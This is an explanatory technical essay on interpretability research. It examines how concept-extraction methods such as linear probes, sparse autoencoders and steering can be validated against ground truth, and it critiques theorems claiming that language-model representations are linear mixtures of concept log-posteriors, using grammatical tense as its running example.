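# Validating concept-extraction methods in interpretability against supervised ground truth

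## What is an extracted concept, and what would make it correct?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers that nobody designed and that people can't interpret directly. Concept-extraction methods turn these numbers into quantities that people have names for, such as the tense or sentiment of a sentence. Researchers use the extracted concepts to explain what a model does, to monitor it, and sometimes to change its output.

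A concept-extraction method always produces something, but there is usually no ground truth to check it against. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, count this as a key obstacle to judging whether an extracted concept is the right one. The common substitute is to compare it with an estimate from a method trained on labelled examples. How informative that comparison is depends on what would make a concept correct, which is not obvious even for grammatical tense. "She drives her car" and "She drove her car" differ in tense and in little else that a reader would notice, but we still have to say what a network must contain to have a concept of that difference.

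### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for the input, called an activation or representation. We write this vector as f(x) for a context x. A single coordinate of the vector seldom has one meaning. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite the example of a unit in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of the literature takes it for granted to justify linear tools.

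The simplest such tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a labelled concept while the network stays frozen. For tense, the researcher collects sentences marked past or present, records f(x) for each, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·f(x) + b is positive for past and negative for present. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for past, present and future in two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They summed the token vectors of each sentence, divided by the square root of its length, and tested the probes on 281 separate sentences. The best probe in each model reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.0, the maximum. Probes on the embedding layer, before any processing of context, already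 scored above 0.9, which is unsurprising because a word like "drove" largely indicates the tense by itself.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active components out of a large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, here with s for the code:

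s = ReLU(W_enc (f(x) − b_pre) + b_enc)

f̂(x) = W_dec s + b_pre

loss = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The encoder, in the first line, multiplies the centred activation by a matrix, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). This yields a code s with many more entries than the activation. The decoder, in the second line, adds up the columns of W_dec, each weighted by its entry in s. The loss combines the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, with a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, whose code has 16 million entries, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

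A feature is one entry of the code together with its column of W_dec, the direction that the entry contributes. Researchers hope that the activation at "drove" will split into features such as past tense, motion and vehicle. But training produces only numbered entries, and someone has to work out what each one represents. Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found features that were active on past-tense text in several languages. To find them, they trained probes on sentences with grammatical labels, estimated how strongly each feature influenced the probe's output, and kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language. They therefore needed labels to identify the past-tense features, even though the autoencoders had learned the dictionary from unlabelled text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability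 Claims to Generalise*, argue more generally that unsupervised methods move supervision to the interpretation stage rather than remove the need for it.

### Concepts as hidden variables

To call a feature correct one has to say what it should equal. The usual way to do so is a latent variable model, a probability model in which unobserved variables generate the observed data. Liu and colleagues write one for text, with x for the context, y for the next token and z for the full setting of all concepts z_1, z_2 and so on:

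p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

Each setting z of the concepts (for example, past tense, cheerful, about cooking) has a probability p(z), and each context and each next token has a probability given z. In this model, the concepts are discrete, may depend on one another in any way, and need not all be identifiable from the text. For example, "They put the keys on the table" can describe a habit or a single event last week, because "put" has the same form in the past and present tense.

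What a reader can have in such a case is a posterior, the probability of a concept's value given the text, p(z_i | x). Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of sentences of this form are past and 40 per cent present, and that "yesterday" turns up in 2 per cent of the past ones and 0.1 per cent of the present ones. For "Yesterday they put the keys on the table", Bayes' rule gives

p(past | x) = (0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97.

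The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), here log 30, or about 3.4. For a two-valued concept, they equal the difference between its two log-posteriors (−0.03 for past, −3.43 for present). Log-odds are convenient because each piece of evidence adds to them. Without "yesterday", the sentence has log-odds of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, and the word adds log 20, about 3.0. Log-odds can also take any real value, as can the score of a linear probe, and the usual way of training a probe treats its score as an estimate of the log-odds.

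Posteriors also affect prediction, since in this model p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z) p(z | x). Suppose the sentence continues with "and", and the word after that is "left" 5% of the time in past-tense sentences and 0.1% of the time in present-tense ones. The probability of "left" is then about 0.048 with "yesterday" in the sentence and 0.030 without it. Liu and colleagues use this dependence to argue that next-token training makes f(x) approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors.

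The hidden variables in a latent variable model are identifiable if the data determine them up to stated ambiguities. Specifying the model does not guarantee this. People accept ambiguity in order and scale, since it does not matter whether tense is variable three or nine, or whether it runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Ideally, that class contains only reorderings and rescalings of the same concepts.

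In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that two or more independent continuous hidden variables can be scrambled in infinitely many ways, so that each new variable depends on every old one, without changing the distribution of the observed data. A method that has only unlabelled data therefore cannot tell the original variables from the scrambled ones. For example, suppose texts are generated from a score for pastness and a score for cheerfulness, which are independent and have the same normal distribution. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and normally distributed. A process that starts from these new scores and converts them back to the old ones before generating text produces the same texts.

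The theorem does not apply directly to a two-valued concept such as tense, and Locatello and colleagues allow that suitable assumptions about the model and the data can make unsupervised disentanglement possible. Sparsity is one such assumption, but it helps only where it is true. The data also need the right variation. If every past-tense sentence in a corpus told a story and no present-tense sentence did, no method could separate tense from storytelling without further assumptions, even with labels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that this limit applies to both supervised and unsupervised methods, and that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory to separate the two concepts.

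### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Suppose we compare a feature with the "true tense" of each sentence in a dataset. "True tense" can mean the label a person gave the sentence, the variable used to generate the sentence, or the variable the network uses when processing it.

Labels are the easiest of these to obtain, but they depend on the labeller. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, assigned tense by a rule based on the verb's grammatical form and compared the results with the labels of an established benchmark. The two agreed on 89 per cent of sentences, so about one sentence in ten had conflicting ground-truth labels. Klerings and colleagues avoided much of this problem by discarding ambiguous sentences, and had GPT-4o write extra examples for the rare categories. This gives clean labels but excludes the sentences whose tense is open to dispute.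 Researchers also have to choose how many tenses to count; Klerings and colleagues count three, and Mueller and colleagues count two.

The generating variable is recorded only when an experimenter generates the data. Mueller and colleagues did this with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities attached, which produced 382,459 training sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and domain. Each label in such data is a copy of the generating variable, whereas an annotator's label for natural text can differ from it. For example, if someone writes "They put the keys on the table" about a daily habit, an annotator might mark it as past tense, and a probe trained on many such labels learns to predict the annotator's guess. Natural text may also lack a generating variable in the required sense, because the idea that a writer chooses a tense before producing the words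 is an assumption of the model, and nobody has observed it.

Neither labels nor a known grammar are enough to identify the variable a network uses, because a probe can recover a correctly labelled property that the training task gave the network no use for. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence encoders (small pre-transformer networks) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every sentence in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the encoders with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. For an encoder trained on the same number of ordinary examples, the accuracy was 82.9 per cent. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors. In a companion experiment on the full training data, probe accuracy for the same type of encoder fell from 82.5 to 61.4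 per cent when the encoder started from random word vectors.

The opposite case is also possible. A network might predict verb forms from the presence of words like "yesterday". That variable would agree with tense on most sentences but not on "Yesterday's paper is on the table". A feature that tracked the variable perfectly would score worse than a probe against tense labels, but it would describe the network better.

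Because true concept labels are lacking, Joshi and colleagues ask what an investigator can find out or do with a representation through a given set of interactions, and leave aside whether it recovers the true hidden variables. This approach represents the evidence more honestly, but its results depend on the tests used, so anyone who reports a match still has to say which of the three things the feature matched.

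### Three places to intervene

A correlation with any of these does not by itself show what a network uses. To find that out, researchers intervene by changing one variable and recording what follows. They can make the change in the generating process, the input text or the activation, and the results are not interchangeable.

To intervene on the generating process, the experimenter sets the concept itself and lets the process produce the rest. With a grammar like that of Mueller and colleagues, one can set tense to past and generate the text again. If time adverbs depend on tense in the grammar, they change too, as they should. This is the cleanest of the interventions, but it is impossible for text that people have already written.

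Intervening on the input text means editing it, for example by changing "drives" to "drove". The two versions form a counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ in only one concept. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines such pairs on the hidden variables, as two settings that agree on every concept but one, and editing the words only approximates this. "They put the keys on the table" reads the same in the past and present tense, so changing its tense gives two identical inputs. Changing "She drives to work these days" to "She drove to work these days" produces a sentence hardly anyone would write, so the pair differs in naturalness as well as tense. Liu and colleagues stress that such pairs are hard to construct, even for human annotators, and use a set covering 27 concepts that earlier researchers had built. Some concepts also have no opposite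 to edit towards. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* gives the example of a well-known feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The third place is inside the network. Steering replaces an activation f(x) with f(x) + αv, where v is a direction and α a strength, and the later layers then run on the result. Klerings and colleagues steered tense by adding a direction at the last token position of one layer, at every step of generation. When the model had to write an arbitrary sentence, 94 per cent of Llama's outputs and 96 per cent of Qwen's were well formed and in the target tense. The best configuration reached only 73 per cent when the model had to repeat or convert a given sentence. These figures are for the most effective layer and strength found in a search. A trained probe classified the tense of the outputs, so the supervised estimate was the standard here too.

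To edit an activation with an autoencoder, the researcher changes the code s to s′ and decodes it. If the decoded vector replaces the activation, everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct is lost, and the measured effect combines that loss with the effect of changing the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this by adding only the difference W_dec(s′ − s) to the original activation. The edited activation may still be one that no text would produce. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence that v can be used to control the output, but hold that more evidence is needed to claim that the network represents tense along v in its ordinary operation.

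### What low reconstruction error leaves open

A low reconstruction error does not show that an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty has learned the correct features. Joshi and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible transformation to the code of any such autoencoder, undo it at the start of the decoder, and obtain exactly the same error. For example, two blends of a past-tense feature and a cheerfulness feature can replace the original two without changing the error.

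The sparsity penalty is meant to rule out such blends. It narrows the choice, but several sparse solutions can reach similar values of the loss. Pushing both reconstruction and sparsity to the limit does not help either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly. Its features would cover the whole space densely, with one for every possible activation, so they would have no structure.

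Sparsity can favour the wrong features. Suppose u and v are unit vectors at right angles, and an activation contains u when the text tells a story, v when it is in the past tense, and u + v when it tells a story in the past tense. Suppose also that the autoencoder has two features, only one of which can be active at a time. If the features are u and v, which are the correct pair, the autoencoder reconstructs u and v exactly but has to drop one direction from u + v, which gives a squared error of 1. If the blend (u + v)/√2 replaces v, the autoencoder reconstructs all stories exactly, and only past-tense text that doesn't tell a story has an error, of 0.5. The blend therefore gives a lower average error when past-tense stories are more than half as common as other past-tense text.

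Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in a larger constructed case with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder that could use 11 features per input learned the true ones. With only 5 allowed, the trained autoencoder mixed correlated features together and reached a mean squared error of 2.73. Under the same limit, an autoencoder they built by hand from the true features had a higher error, 4.88. They also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary does not minimise the expected error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

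This goes further than Joshi and colleagues' view that low reconstruction error and sparsity are necessary but not sufficient for recovering the concepts. If the limit on active features is too tight, the correct dictionary will not have the lowest error. However, the experiment assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that activations are sums of separate directions. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect way to estimate it, and conclude from it that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

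## What does theory say a language model's representation contains?

We need a theory of what next-token training puts into f(x) to say which concepts the activations contain. Liu and colleagues derive their linear mixture of log-posteriors from the latent variable model of text, and *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for individual concepts. If they are right, the correct value for a tense feature is the log-probability that the text is in the past tense, and a probe trained on labels estimates the same quantity.

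### From token probabilities to concept probabilities

At its last layer, a language model holds a representation f(x) of m numbers. Every token y in the vocabulary has an output vector g(y) of the same length. The model multiplies the two and normalises with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when two of them are compared:

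log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₀))·f(x)

The log-odds between two tokens are therefore a linear function of the representation. In the simplest case they are also the log-odds of a concept. Suppose that tense is the only concept, that "drove" occurs only in past-tense text and that "drives" occurs only in present-tense text. Then p(drove | x) = p(drove | past) p(past | x), and likewise for "drives", which gives

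log [p(drove | x) / p(drives | x)] = log [p(past | x) / p(present | x)] + log [p(drove | past) / p(drives | present)]

The last term is the same for every context. If a model predicts these two words correctly, its representation must contain the log-odds of past tense, up to a constant, along the direction g(drove) − g(drives).

Few tokens reveal a concept so plainly, and the general derivation has to cope with the rest. In the model p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z), the context and the next token are connected only through the concepts z. Bayes' rule then gives, for every setting z that x and y both allow,

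log p(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | z) − log p(z | x, y)

The left side does not depend on z, so the right side can be averaged over z with any weights. Both papers use p(z | y), the probability of each setting given the token alone:

log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | y) log p(z | x) + b_y − h_y(x)

Here b_y = Σ_z p(z | y) log p(y | z) is a constant for each token. The last term, h_y(x) = Σ_z p(z | y) log p(z | x, y), varies with the context, so proving the theorems requires eliminating it.

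The next step is to choose a reference token y₀ and m other tokens, and to subtract the equation for y₀ from each of the others:

(g(y_j) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σ_z [p(z | y_j) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | x) + (b_j − b₀) − (h_j(x) − h₀(x))

This makes m equations for the m unknown numbers in f(x). Let G be the square matrix whose columns are the differences g(y_j) − g(y₀), let D be the matrix whose rows contain the differences in square brackets, and let ℓ(x) be the vector of log-posteriors log p(z | x) for all settings z. With β for the constants and r(x) for the differences in h, the equations read Gᵀf(x) = Dℓ(x) + β − r(x). If G has an inverse, then

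f(x) = Aℓ(x) + b − (Gᵀ)⁻¹r(x), where A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹D and b = (Gᵀ)⁻¹β

Given the model, this identity is exact as long as all the logarithms are finite. The theorem is that the remainder r(x) is also negligible, so f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b. The mixing matrix A comes from D, so a setting of the concepts affects the representation only to the extent that its probability depends on the token.

### Why one concept needs a second theorem

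In the 2025 theorem, ℓ(x) has one entry for each joint setting of all the concepts, such as "past tense, cheerful, about cooking". With 27 two-valued concepts, it has 2²⁷ entries, about 134 million. None of them is the log-posterior of past tense alone. Computing that requires adding up the probabilities of all the settings that include past tense and then taking the logarithm. *Concept Component Analysis* points out that no linear operation on the joint log-posteriors does this in general.

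For example, suppose two texts are each in the past tense with probability 0.9. That probability splits between cheerful and gloomy as 0.45 and 0.45 in the first text, and as 0.89 and 0.01 in the second. The two joint log-posteriors are −0.80 and −0.80 for the first text and −0.12 and −4.61 for the second, but the log-posterior of past tense is −0.11 for both. A weighted sum of the joint log-posteriors that measured tense would have to be the same for every such split, which is possible only if both weights are zero.

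The 2026 theorem therefore replaces the joint log-posteriors with those of single concepts:

f(x) ≈ A′[log p(z₁ | x); log p(z₂ | x); …] + b

The vector in brackets stacks the log-posteriors of every value of every concept, so 27 two-valued concepts give 54 entries. A linear operation can in principle pick out one of them, and the extraction method named in the paper's title tries to do so without labels. To get from ℓ(x) to this vector, the proof approximates each joint log-posterior as a sum of single-concept log-posteriors, for example log p(past, cheerful | x) ≈ log p(past | x) + log p(cheerful | x). Multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix S of zeros and ones computes these sums for all settings at once, so A′ = AS.

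The sum is exact if the concepts are independent of one another given the text. The paper argues for it in a different way. It assumes that the text almost determines the concepts, and proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint posterior and the product of the single posteriors then goes to zero. (This divergence is the average difference between the two log-probabilities, weighted by the joint posterior.)

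A small divergence is not enough, as a counterexample that is not in the paper shows. Let two concepts have the joint setting (0, 0) with probability 1 − e and (1, 1) with probability e. The divergence goes to zero with e, and is 0.056 at e = 0.01. But the joint log-probability of (1, 1) is then log 0.01 = −4.6, while the sum of the single log-probabilities is −9.2. The error is as large as the quantity itself, and it grows as e shrinks. The divergence is still small because it gives this setting a weight of only 0.01. The matrix D weights the settings by p(z | y_j) − p(z | y₀), which does not depend on the text and need not be small for settings that the text makes improbable. Those settings also matter because they contain almost all the variation in the log-posterior, which is always close to zero for the near-certain setting.

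The step from joint to single log-posteriors requires the concepts to be at least approximately independent given the text, and near-certainty does not make them so. For concepts that go together even in a single sentence, such as past tense and storytelling, the 2026 formula may inaccurately describe what the representation contains even where the 2025 formula is accurate.

### Optimal training, suitable concepts and diverse tokens

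Both theorems assume that the model's predictions equal the true probabilities p(y | x), which would require enough data, an expressive enough network and successful optimisation. *Concept Component Analysis* describes such an assumption as canonical in identifiability theory. The assumption constrains language itself, because a softmax with m dimensions can express the true probabilities only if the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token, has a rank of at most m + 1. It also requires training to get the logarithms of the probabilities right, since the derivation uses them directly. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, weights each token by its true probability, so a model close to the minimum can still be far off on the logarithm of a rare token's probability.

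The result also applies only to the last layer, because it relies on the softmax formula. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that earlier studies often found linear concept structure in intermediate layers, and that this structure may fade or change before the output. Researchers frequently train sparse autoencoders on those intermediate layers, where the theorems apply at most by analogy.

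The concepts have to be discrete. Liu and colleagues support this by citing topics such as sports, politics or technology, which people treat as categories. Many earlier latent variable models assumed continuous variables for mathematical convenience, but continuous variables fit text poorly. The model can still include a graded attribute like politeness if the modeller divides it into levels and chooses their number and boundaries.

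A stronger assumption is that the next token is independent of the context once the concepts are given. If a story introduces a Mrs Abernathy and a character later says "Good morning, Mrs", the next token depends on the name, so the name must be one of the concepts. The assumption can always be satisfied by counting everything that affects the next token as a concept, but z then contains many things besides tense, sentiment and topic, often without everyday names. The theorems would hold for this larger collection, and the 27 concepts for which researchers have good labels would be a small part of the mixture.

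The diversity condition requires m + 1 tokens for which G is invertible. Both papers cite an argument by Roeder and colleagues that randomly initialised and randomly updated output vectors are linearly dependent with probability zero. The argument is convincing, but an invertible matrix can still be nearly singular. The singular values of G, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions, are a more useful diagnostic. If the smallest is zero, G has no inverse. If it is 0.01, inverting G can multiply an error by 100, so a remainder of length 0.05 in the token equations can become an error of 5 in the formula for f(x). Since the scale of f(x) and g(y) is arbitrary, the relevant measure is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. One can choose the m + 1 tokens that minimise this ratio, provided they also meet the other conditions.

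The diversity condition used to be stricter. *Concept Component Analysis* restates the 2025 theorem with a G that has as many columns as there are joint settings, and adds the condition that the differences in the tokens' concept posteriors also form an invertible matrix. The current version of *I Predict Therefore I Am* requires only m + 1 tokens. The theorem therefore applies to models with far fewer dimensions than joint settings, but its conclusion is weaker. Under the old conditions A was invertible, so the log-posteriors could be recovered from f(x). Now many different vectors ℓ(x) can produce the same f(x), and undoing the mixing requires an extra assumption such as sparsity.

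### Near-certainty and the remainder

Both papers remove the remainder by assuming that the concepts are almost certain. The 2026 theorem requires the entropy H(z | x) to approach zero, so the text alone must nearly determine every concept. The 2025 theorem requires only that the text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, with the most probable setting having probability 1 − ε for ε close to zero. Liu and colleagues allow for a positive ε because a speaker's intent or tone may not be evident from the words. Both conditions are stricter than they look because they apply to all concepts jointly. If a text determines each of 100 independent concepts with 99 per cent certainty, the most probable joint setting has a probability of only 0.37.

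The second requirement is that, for the tokens used to build G, the total-variation (TV) distance between p(z | y_j) and p(z | y₀) shrinks faster than 1/|log ε| as ε goes to zero. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Both theorems include this requirement, but the 2026 version uses 1 − e^(−H(z|x)) in place of ε. The reasoning is that a token usually depends on only a few concepts, while each concept can lead to many tokens, so replacing one token with another should change the distribution over all concepts only a little. The 2025 proof bounds each entry of the remainder by roughly 2·TV·|log ε| + δ, where δ comes from a further condition discussed below.

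The bound has a gap because it treats the log probability of every improbable setting as about log ε. A setting can be much less probable than ε, which makes its log probability larger in magnitude than the bound allows. A lower limit on the probabilities would fix this.

A more serious problem is that the same argument applies to Dℓ(x), the term the theorem is meant to keep. Dℓ(x) is also a sum of differences p(z | y_j) − p(z | y₀) multiplied by logarithms, so a small total-variation distance makes it small too. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Lemma D.3 is meant to justify discarding the remainder, which contains log p(z | x, y). But the lemma is stated for log p(z | x), which is the signal, so taken literally it proves that the signal vanishes.

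It then matters whether the remainder shrinks faster than the signal. Neither paper compares the two, but the comparison is easy for a single concept. Suppose past and present tense are equally common, one token is R times as frequent in past-tense text as in present-tense text, and a second token has the same two frequencies swapped. The constants β then cancel. For a text that is in the past tense with probability 0.99, and so has concept log-odds of 4.6, the terms are as follows.

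| Frequency ratio R | Total-variation distance | Signal Dℓ(x) | Token log-odds Gᵀf(x) | Remainder r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.53 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 4.59 | 4.50 | 0.09 |

Reducing the distance from 0.33 to 0.01 shrinks the signal and the remainder in the same proportion. The remainder stays more than half as large as the signal, so f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b holds only because both sides are close to a constant. The approximation is good in the last row, where the tense is almost certain given the tokens and the total-variation condition fails badly.

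The remainder makes up a larger share of the signal as the tense becomes more certain. With R = 2, it is 1 per cent of the signal when the probability of past tense is 0.6, 25 per cent at 0.9, 56 per cent at 0.99 and 70 per cent at 0.999. This happens because p(y | x) is a weighted average of p(y | past) and p(y | present), so the log-odds between the two tokens can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the concept's log-odds have no limit. When the probability of past tense rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the concept's log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9, but the token log-odds rise only from 0.68 to 0.69. A representation that only had to predict these two tokens would therefore hardly distinguish a text at 0.99 from one at 0.999.

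In the example, the linear form still works when the text leaves the tense uncertain, and it works over a wide range when the vocabulary contains tokens specific to one tense, as real vocabularies do. The token log-odds also always rise with the probability of past tense, so a classifier could separate the tenses perfectly even where f(x) is far from linear in the log-posterior.

The further condition behind δ, which only the 2025 theorem has, limits how much the choice of token can change the posterior: log p(z | x, y_j) and log p(z | x, y₀) may differ by at most δ for every z. Liu and colleagues call it mild, but the proof needs δ to go to zero, and Bayes' rule shows what this would imply. The difference between the two logarithms equals

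log [p(y_j | z) / p(y₀ | z)] − log [p(y_j | x) / p(y₀ | x)]

The first term does not depend on the context, so if the whole expression is within δ of zero for every z and every context, the token log-odds of any two contexts differ by at most 2δ. As δ goes to zero with G fixed, f(x) becomes the same vector for all contexts. The only exception is when different contexts rule out different settings entirely, which makes some of the log-posteriors infinite.

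The same difficulty arises when certainty is exact. According to the 2025 theorem, the formula holds without error when ε = 0. The proof's reasoning is that p(z | x, y) is then 1 for a single setting, whose logarithm is 0, so the remainder vanishes. But h_y(x) averages over every setting that the token allows, and all the others contribute log 0, which is minus infinity. The conclusion holds only if the token alone determines the setting, as "drove" and "drives" did when tense was the only concept. In that case, the total-variation distance is 1, the largest possible value. For the 2026 theorem, exact certainty means that every log-posterior is either 0 or minus infinity, which no finite activation can represent as a linear mixture. As H(z | x) → 0, the formula therefore approaches a point where it has no meaning.

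### Checks on trained models and simulated text

Liu and colleagues tried to show that the remainder is small in practice. They trained one probe for each of their 27 concepts, scaled the output probabilities to sum to one, and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The total-variation distances to a reference concept ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. They estimated ε as 0.7473. Multiplying each distance by |log 0.7473| = 0.29 gave at most 0.086, which they took as evidence that the remainder is negligible.

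The numbers are evidence against this. An ε of 0.75 means the most probable entry has probability 0.25. Since 0.75 is the 5th percentile of the ε estimates, only about one input in twenty was more concentrated. The product is small because ε is close to 1, whereas the theorem is about ε close to 0. With ε = 0.01, the largest distance would give a product of 1.35. The stand-in is also poor, because 27 separate yes-or-no concepts are not alternatives whose probabilities should sum to one, and the distances are between concepts although the condition is about tokens.

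They also took the accuracy of linear probes on held-out word pairs as a sign that the remainder is small. For most concepts, the probes had high accuracy over three random splits. But high accuracy shows only that a plane separates the two classes, and the table above includes cases where a plane separates them even though the remainder exceeds half the signal.

Simulated data allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the concepts. Liu and colleagues generated two-valued concepts from random directed graphs, in which each concept's probability depends on its parents, with parameters drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8. They numbered the possible combinations of concept values in a random order and used the binary digits of these numbers as the observed data. To imitate next-token prediction, they trained a small network with three layers of 256 units to predict one hidden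 digit from the rest. They then used logistic regression to predict the concepts from the network's representation.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues arranged three concepts in a chain and varied the number of observed digits, up to the full pool of 24. More digits determine the concepts more completely, and the classifier's accuracy rose with the number of digits. In the second, they varied the number of concepts from four to eight and the density of the graph from one to three expected edges per concept. The concepts remained linearly classifiable in every setting, with five random seeds each. This supports the claim that the result does not require a particular structure among the concepts and holds even when they depend strongly on one another.

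The simulations are weaker support for the log-posterior formula. They allow p(z | x) to be calculated exactly, so one could plot f(x) against the true log-posteriors, but the reported measure is classification accuracy. The set-up also departs from the theorem's conditions. Each digit is a fixed function of the concepts, so no setting of the concepts can produce both 0 and 1, and the total-variation distance between the two outcomes is 1. The simulations thus belong with the last row of the table, where tokens are highly informative about concepts, and the simple "drove" and "drives" argument would predict good results there.

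### Linear structure from gradient descent

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* explains linear structure without claiming that representations contain log-posteriors. It assumes that concepts are binary and that each token corresponds to a value for every concept, so the concepts can be read off the next token. A context fixes only some of these values. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the language model has to divide the probability between "king" and "queen".

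The paper's first theorem is about contexts that leave a concept open. The softmax formula gives the log-odds of "king" against "queen" in such a context d as f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)), and similarly for "man" and "woman". Suppose the learned log-odds of male against female are the same for both pairs and in all these contexts. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same inner product with every such f(d), so their projections onto the span of these f(d) are equal. This supposition holds if all concepts are independent. For dependent concepts, the paper proves the weaker result that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

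Equal log-odds in every context is a strong assumption about language, and in the paper's simulations linear structure appeared even for random graphs and parameters that do not satisfy it. In the second theorem, this structure results from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss. The theorem covers contexts that determine the concept. After a text about a female ruler, the correct probability of "king" is zero, which the softmax function can approach but never reach. The loss therefore has no minimum, and g(king) − g(queen) keeps growing as long as training continues, but its direction converges. Earlier work on classification had proved that gradient descent in this situation converges to the direction that separates the two classes with the widest margin. Here the classes are the contexts that determine "male" and those that determine "female".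 These classes are the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", so both difference vectors end up pointing the same way.

This account applies where the log-posterior theorems break down, because it relies on exact certainty and does not need the logarithm of zero to be finite. However, the theorem covers only part of training. It holds the context representations fixed, considers one context for each value of the concept, and replaces the softmax loss with a simpler exponential one. The paper presents this as a subproblem of next-token prediction, not as a description of the whole optimisation.

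If the log-posterior formula holds, it holds for any model that predicts optimally, however it was trained, whereas the second theorem, on gradient descent, depends on the training procedure. Both explanations imply that pairs of words differing in one concept should differ along a common direction, so finding such a direction does not decide between them. Distances along it would be more informative. If f(x) is linear in the log-posteriors, then raising the probability of past tense from 0.9 to 0.99 should move the representation slightly further than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, because the log-odds increase by 2.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The gradient-descent theorem does not imply anything about these distances.

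## How does an intervention on a concept change its posterior?

If f(x) is linear in the log-posteriors, changing "She drives to work" to "She drove to work" should move the representation along one direction, by a distance proportional to the change in the log-odds of past tense. Adding the same movement to another text's activation should shift that text's log-odds by the same amount. Liu and colleagues derive both statements from their theorem, and add that a linear classifier trained on such pairs recovers the posterior. They use a probe as the reference for sparse autoencoders because of this last claim, so any comparison with a probe depends on the conditions under which that claim holds.

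### The difference between two texts

Let ℓ_k(x) be the log-posteriors of concept z_k, with one entry for each value, and let A_k be the block of columns of the mixing matrix that multiplies them. The single-concept formula then reads

f(x) ≈ A₁ℓ₁(x) + A₂ℓ₂(x) + … + b

Take a counterfactual pair x₀ and x₁ in which only concept k differs. Subtracting one formula from the other removes b. It also removes every other block, provided that the other log-posteriors are the same for both texts, and leaves

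f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ A_k[ℓ_k(x₁) − ℓ_k(x₀)]

For a two-valued concept such as tense, this simplifies further. Each row of the matrix D is a difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero. Adding the same constant to both log-posteriors of tense therefore leaves f(x) unchanged, which means that the two columns of A_k are exact opposites. With v for the past-tense column and L(x) for the log-odds of past tense,

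f(x₁) − f(x₀) ≈ v[L(x₁) − L(x₀)]

Liu and colleagues get a single direction by assuming that the concept is almost certain, and equally certain, in both texts. The zero sums make that assumption unnecessary. The zero sums also refine the familiar observation that "king" minus "queen" resembles "man" minus "woman". The two differences should be parallel because both pairs change gender, but they have the same length only if both pairs shift the log-odds of gender equally.

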